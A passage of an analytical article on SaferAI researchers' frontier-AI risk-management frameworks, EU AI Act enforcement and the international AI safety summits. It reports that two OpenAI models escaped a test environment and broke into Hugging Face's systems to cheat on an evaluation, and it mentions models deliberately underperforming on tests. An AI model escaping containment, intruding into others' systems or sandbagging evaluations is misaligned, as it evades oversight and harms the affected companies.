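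### Enforcement since August 2026

The companies' duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. By July 2025, the heads of 46 companies had asked for a two-year pause on the duties, and the US government had objected to the Code. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) confirms that the enforcement powers still took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models itself and request access to them.

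Companies that break the rules face fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Papadatos doubts that these fines are enough, because many AI companies already spend far more than they earn and might treat a fine as one more cost. Campos expected the AI Office to put pressure on companies gradually and fine them only late in the process, after which the cases would probably go to court.

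*From Code to Compliance*, by policy researchers at the think tank interface, had warned that the Code would depend on political will and the capacity to enforce it. Capacity looks like the more immediate problem. The unit responsible had 36 staff to deal with some of the richest companies in the world (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

Days before the powers took effect, two OpenAI models had escaped from a secure test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Loss of control is one of the four risks that the Code requires companies to assess. But the Act covers only models on the EU market, so the Code does not apply to models that a company keeps for its own research. Papadatos had called this a crucial gap a year earlier, because a model can escape its developer's control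 before any customer uses it.

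## Research and public positions on AI risk

Touzet co-wrote four SaferAI papers about AI risk in 2025. She is fourth of six authors on *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* by Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), which appeared in February. She is first of nine authors, and the corresponding author, on *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* by Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025). This paper is the best guide to her own views, though she shares them with her co-authors. Her colleague Malcolm Murray led the other two papers, which develop a way to quantify AI risk and apply it to cyberattacks. She also wrote a commentary with Campos on the Paris AI summit of February 2025.

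### From a risk limit to measurable thresholds

When Campos and colleagues wrote the framework, AI companies' safety policies listed capabilities that would worry the companies but did not state how much risk they would accept. Campos and colleagues feared that without such a limit, risk would keep rising as models improved and safeguards fell behind. Their framework has four parts, which they took largely from older industries.

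The first part is risk identification. The developer works through the dangers in the published literature and may leave one out only if scientists agree that it is negligible or does not apply to the model. Testers inside and outside the company then look for unlisted dangers. For example, a model that learned little about pathogens in training may still help someone make one if it can take in long documents on the subject. The developer also carries out risk modelling, which the Code of Practice later included too.

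In the second part, risk analysis and evaluation, the developer sets a risk tolerance. Campos and colleagues would eventually like the tolerance to combine numerical values for probability and severity. For now, they would accept the probability of a described event, such as at most a 10% chance a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

Testers cannot measure such a limit directly, so the developer translates it into two things they can measure. A *key risk indicator* is a proxy for the danger, such as the model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A *key control indicator* is a proxy for the strength of the safeguards, such as how often testers trick the model into helping them. The developer links the two with a rule that if the score passes a certain point, the safeguards must reach a certain strength. If they cannot, development stops until they can.

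An example with invented numbers shows how the three quantities depend on each other. Suppose criminals try to break into hospital computers 200 times a year, 1% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs €5 million. The expected harm is €10 million a year. A new model would raise the success rate to 4% and the expected harm to €40 million, adding €30 million a year. The tolerance is €6 million of added harm a year.

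The safeguards must therefore remove 80% of the added harm. If an attacker still has the old 1% chance after the model refuses to help, the model must refuse at least 80% of attempts.

| Invented case | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 200 | 1% | €5 million | €10 million |
| Model without safeguards | 200 | 4% | €5 million | €40 million |
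| Model that refuses in 80% of attempts | 160 without help, 40 with help | 1% without help, 4% with help | €5 million | €16 million |

Under the developer's rule, once the model reaches the test score at which experts expect a 4% success rate, its safeguards must work in 80% of attempts. A stronger model that raised the success rate to 7% would add €60 million, and its safeguards would have to work in 90% of attempts. If the best available safeguards work in only 80%, the developer has to stay with the weaker model. Campos and colleagues expect this to be the usual case because few safeguards exist for the gravest risks, so capability is the main thing a developer can vary.

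Their own example, also fictional, is about theft of the model. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, the company must maintain level 3 on a scale of security measures to keep the chance of about $500 million in damage below 1% a year. They add that existing methods could not yet properly establish such a link.

In the third part, risk treatment, developers put safeguards in place and keep checking them during training and after release. Some safeguards limit access to the model, and others limit what users can do with it. Past a certain level of capability, Campos and colleagues also want positive evidence that a dangerous model will not cause harm. In early 2025 nobody had a method that could strongly guarantee this, so they ask developers for a credible plan to create one. Under their own rule, a developer whose model reached that level before the plan succeeded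 would have to stop.

Risk governance, the last part, sets out who makes decisions about risk and who checks them. A named manager owns each risk. A chief risk officer advises and challenges the managers but owns no risks, so that the person giving the advice isn't also trying to meet a release date. The board and independent auditors oversee both roles. Campos and colleagues want most of the risk management work done before the final training run, because good security takes a long time to build and commercial pressure is greatest just before a release.

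They think that regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process, but they ask companies to publish their own until then. The EU's Code of Practice later asked companies to set such limits in Measure 4.1, which is quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). But Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that companies still mostly use capability thresholds and often leave out the safety margin that the Code requires.

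### Scenarios and estimates

The if-then rule depends on sound reasoning that connects a test score to real-world harm, which Campos and colleagues admitted the field lacked. To address this gap, Touzet and colleagues argue that risk modelling should combine building scenarios with estimating their likelihood and severity. The scenarios reveal routes to harm that estimates alone would miss, and the estimates help people decide which route to block first.

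There are two main ways to build a scenario. An event tree starts from an event, such as the release of a model that writes convincing phishing emails, and branches forward according to whether criminals adapt the model, whether existing defences catch the emails, and whether the attack reaches a power grid. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

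Most of the steps have no past data to draw on, so the modellers ask experts for estimates. In a Delphi study, experts give anonymous estimates, see a summary of the others' reasons and then revise. They give ranges instead of single figures, and a computer samples from the ranges thousands of times to show how widely the result could vary.

Multiplying the average chances of the steps can give a badly wrong estimate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack has two steps and that half of the attackers are skilled. Skilled attackers have a 90% chance at each step and the others 10%, so the average at each step is 50%. Multiplying the averages gives a 25% chance that an attack succeeds. The correct figure is 41%, because the attackers who get through the first step are mostly skilled. Touzet and colleagues recommend keeping track of such connections with Bayesian networks, which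 are diagrams of which events influence which others.

Touzet and colleagues also distinguish risk models from safety cases, which Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to use. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. Its writers look for evidence to support that conclusion and may overlook ways the system could fail. Touzet and colleagues would use a risk model as evidence within a safety case, but would not replace the risk model with a safety case.

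### What older industries do

Touzet had often done comparative work on countries at the OECD. In this paper, she and her co-authors compare nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and find two approaches to safety. A deterministic analysis checks whether a system would survive a particular accident, however unlikely. A probabilistic analysis covers as many accidents as possible and estimates how often each would happen and how bad it would be.

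Nuclear regulators use both worst-case tests and probability estimates. A plant must show that it can survive a burst coolant pipe even if its most important safety system fails at the same time. Engineers also model thousands of accident sequences, a practice that began with an American study in 1975. It became more common after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, when equipment failures and human errors combined in a way that was hard to foresee with the older analysis. In aviation, an aircraft must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst point of take-off. Banks rely mostly on probabilities, but supervisors also make them show that they could survive a severe recession.

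The US Navy's submarine programme relies least on probability estimates. It certifies a boat only on verifiable evidence, and it does not accept these estimates for certification because nobody can verify them. Cybersecurity most resembles AI because data are scarce, victims often don't disclose attacks, and attackers adapt to each new defence.

Touzet and colleagues conclude that regulators often make risk modelling compulsory, following international standards, and that all five industries mix the two approaches. They sketch an arrangement for AI in which developers would build and update the risk models, independent experts would audit them, and regulators would compare the results with a limit set in advance before certifying an AI model for release. They leave policymakers to decide what the limit should be and whether AI needs an international body like those for aviation and nuclear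 power.

Touzet and colleagues also argue that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that developers should have to prove this. Current AI models do not allow such proofs. Engineers design a reactor part by part, but a model's behaviour emerges from training, so nobody can list every accident to test. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety people can verify.

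This goes further than their comparison supports. A reactor that passes the coolant test can survive that accident, but the nuclear industry still estimates a nonzero frequency of core damage. The comparison does support requiring AI systems to pass certain tests regardless of how likely an accident is.

### Can anyone estimate these probabilities?

The obvious objection is that the numbers are guesses. If the model in the hospital example raised the chance of success to 13% instead of the estimated 4%, safeguards that worked in 80% of attempts would let through €24 million of added harm. That is four times the tolerance, but the paperwork would still show the risk as acceptable. There are no past cases of loss of control over an AI system from which to correct such a guess.

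*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that limits on risk are more principled than limits on capability but harder to evaluate.

Touzet and colleagues accept much of this. They don't claim that numbers are more accurate than words, and they warn that people give too much weight to figures that look precise. But they argue that numbers can be given with their uncertainty, and that they show which step of a scenario most needs a safeguard or a better test. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025), on which Touzet is seventh of eight authors, adds that a numerical prediction can be proved wrong. If a model predicts ten times the usual damage and the damage stays flat, somebody has to revise the model, whereas a prediction of a "significant" rise is hard to refute.

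Another reply in the framework paper is that a company that releases a model has already accepted some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, whether or not it states the level. If the company refuses to estimate the risk, outsiders can't examine that judgement.

The first large trial of the method was *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025), on which Touzet is eighth of 20 authors. It modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, estimating for each the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage. In seven of the nine, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk.

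Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one of the scenarios. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about chances of success, and they disagreed more on harder hacking tasks. To get more estimates, the team also had language models play the part of experts. The models' probabilities were close to the humans', but their estimates of quantities were often lower and they expressed less uncertainty, which is worrying in a tool for estimating danger. The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

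The method can already help to rank risks and show where experts disagree. Touzet and colleagues also want regulators to compare the results with a fixed limit before a release, but the estimates are least ready for this use because it depends on the exact number.

In April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still described risk modelling for frontier AI as nascent and warned that scores can hide uncertainty behind false precision. Those colleagues included Papadatos and Gealy of SaferAI, who favour the method. Touzet and colleagues also say risk modelling could get harder as AI improves, because models may become too capable for the tests to measure or may deliberately do badly on them.

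### The commentary on the Paris summit

Governments would have to agree on limits before regulators could apply them across borders, and in early 2025 governments seemed to be losing interest. The first in a series of AI summits, hosted by Britain at Bletchley Park in 2023, focused on safety. A second followed in Seoul, and a third in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Campos and Touzet called the Paris summit a setback for global AI risk management in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*.

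Campos and Touzet accused the Paris summit of sidelining the roughly 100 scientists behind the International AI Safety Report, a summary of the evidence on AI risks. Companies had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks in time for the Paris summit, but its programme included no follow-up on this promise. Meanwhile, governments and companies were announcing huge investments, including $112 billion in France, and Campos and Touzet expected this spending to increase the risks.

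The French organisers had wanted a different kind of meeting. They presented it as AI's equivalent of the UN climate conferences, brought in 100 countries and added days of scientific and cultural events. There is a good case for this breadth, because AI affects jobs and public services in countries that will never build a frontier model, and a small group of states with AI companies has little standing to make rules for the rest. Touzet's OECD work on disabled workers would have fitted the broader agenda well. The stronger part of the complaint is that the organisers dropped the companies' promises, which a broad agenda did not require.

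Campos and Touzet saw three signs of hope. The first was the technical progress presented at side events. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes one of these events, which brought nuclear and aviation specialists together with Google DeepMind, Meta and the EU AI Office to discuss how much risk is too much. SaferAI also took part, so Campos and Touzet were partly praising their own circle's work.

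The second hope was the EU. Early drafts of the Code of Practice looked promising, and the Commission's president had proposed a European AI research council modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory. This hope has held up best, because the final Code kept its risk management duties.

Britain's refusal to sign the summit declaration was the third. The government had complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address security. Campos and Touzet took the refusal as a possible sign that Britain would defend the Bletchley approach, and suggested that it could form an "AI risk management bloc" with the EU. The refusal is weak evidence for that, because the United States also did not sign, and its vice-president had used the summit to warn against too much regulation.

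Campos and Touzet also suggested splitting future summits into two tracks, an idea from an Oxford report. One track would cover frontier AI safety, and the other, with more participants, would cover the public benefits of AI. If that failed, governments could create a new forum, as they had for nuclear energy. Campos and Touzet cite the 1955 Geneva conference, where specialists from rival countries shared knowledge about civilian nuclear power. By their account, the conference drew attention to safety and led to a lasting international forum at the height of the Cold War.

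The precedent of the Geneva conference gives their argument only limited support. President Eisenhower had proposed an international atomic energy agency in 1953, so the conference was not solely responsible for the one that opened in 1957. Sharing civilian knowledge also had a drawback. In 1974, India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The Geneva conference also attracted governments by talking about benefits, much as the French organisers were trying to do in Paris.

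### What became of the proposals

India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. It kept the agenda broad and did not adopt the two tracks.

France then began something like a separate safety track. In November 2026 President Macron gathered about 50 participants in Paris and online, including heads of government, AI company leaders and researchers. According to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*, they backed independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents and accountability for developers. The Élysée published the resulting text, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), on 9 November. In the version the Dutch government published on Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories accept that no state, company or international organisation can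 manage all the risks alone.

The Paris Call is much closer to what Campos and Touzet had asked for, although nothing suggests that their commentary led to it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that six countries and ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories promised ways to shut models down and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the call lacked teeth. By the standard of SaferAI's framework, the lack of common risk limits is the most important omission, because tests and alerts can reveal a risk but someone still has to decide whether it is too high.

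The UK-EU bloc has not taken the form Campos and Touzet imagined. The EU has relied on its own law, while Britain has turned to the larger G20. After the Paris meeting, Britain wanted to take international AI norms to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). On 30 November, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, named the plan the Manchester Compact. His office says it will cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Unlike the Paris Call, the G20 includes the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so either could block a limit on risk.
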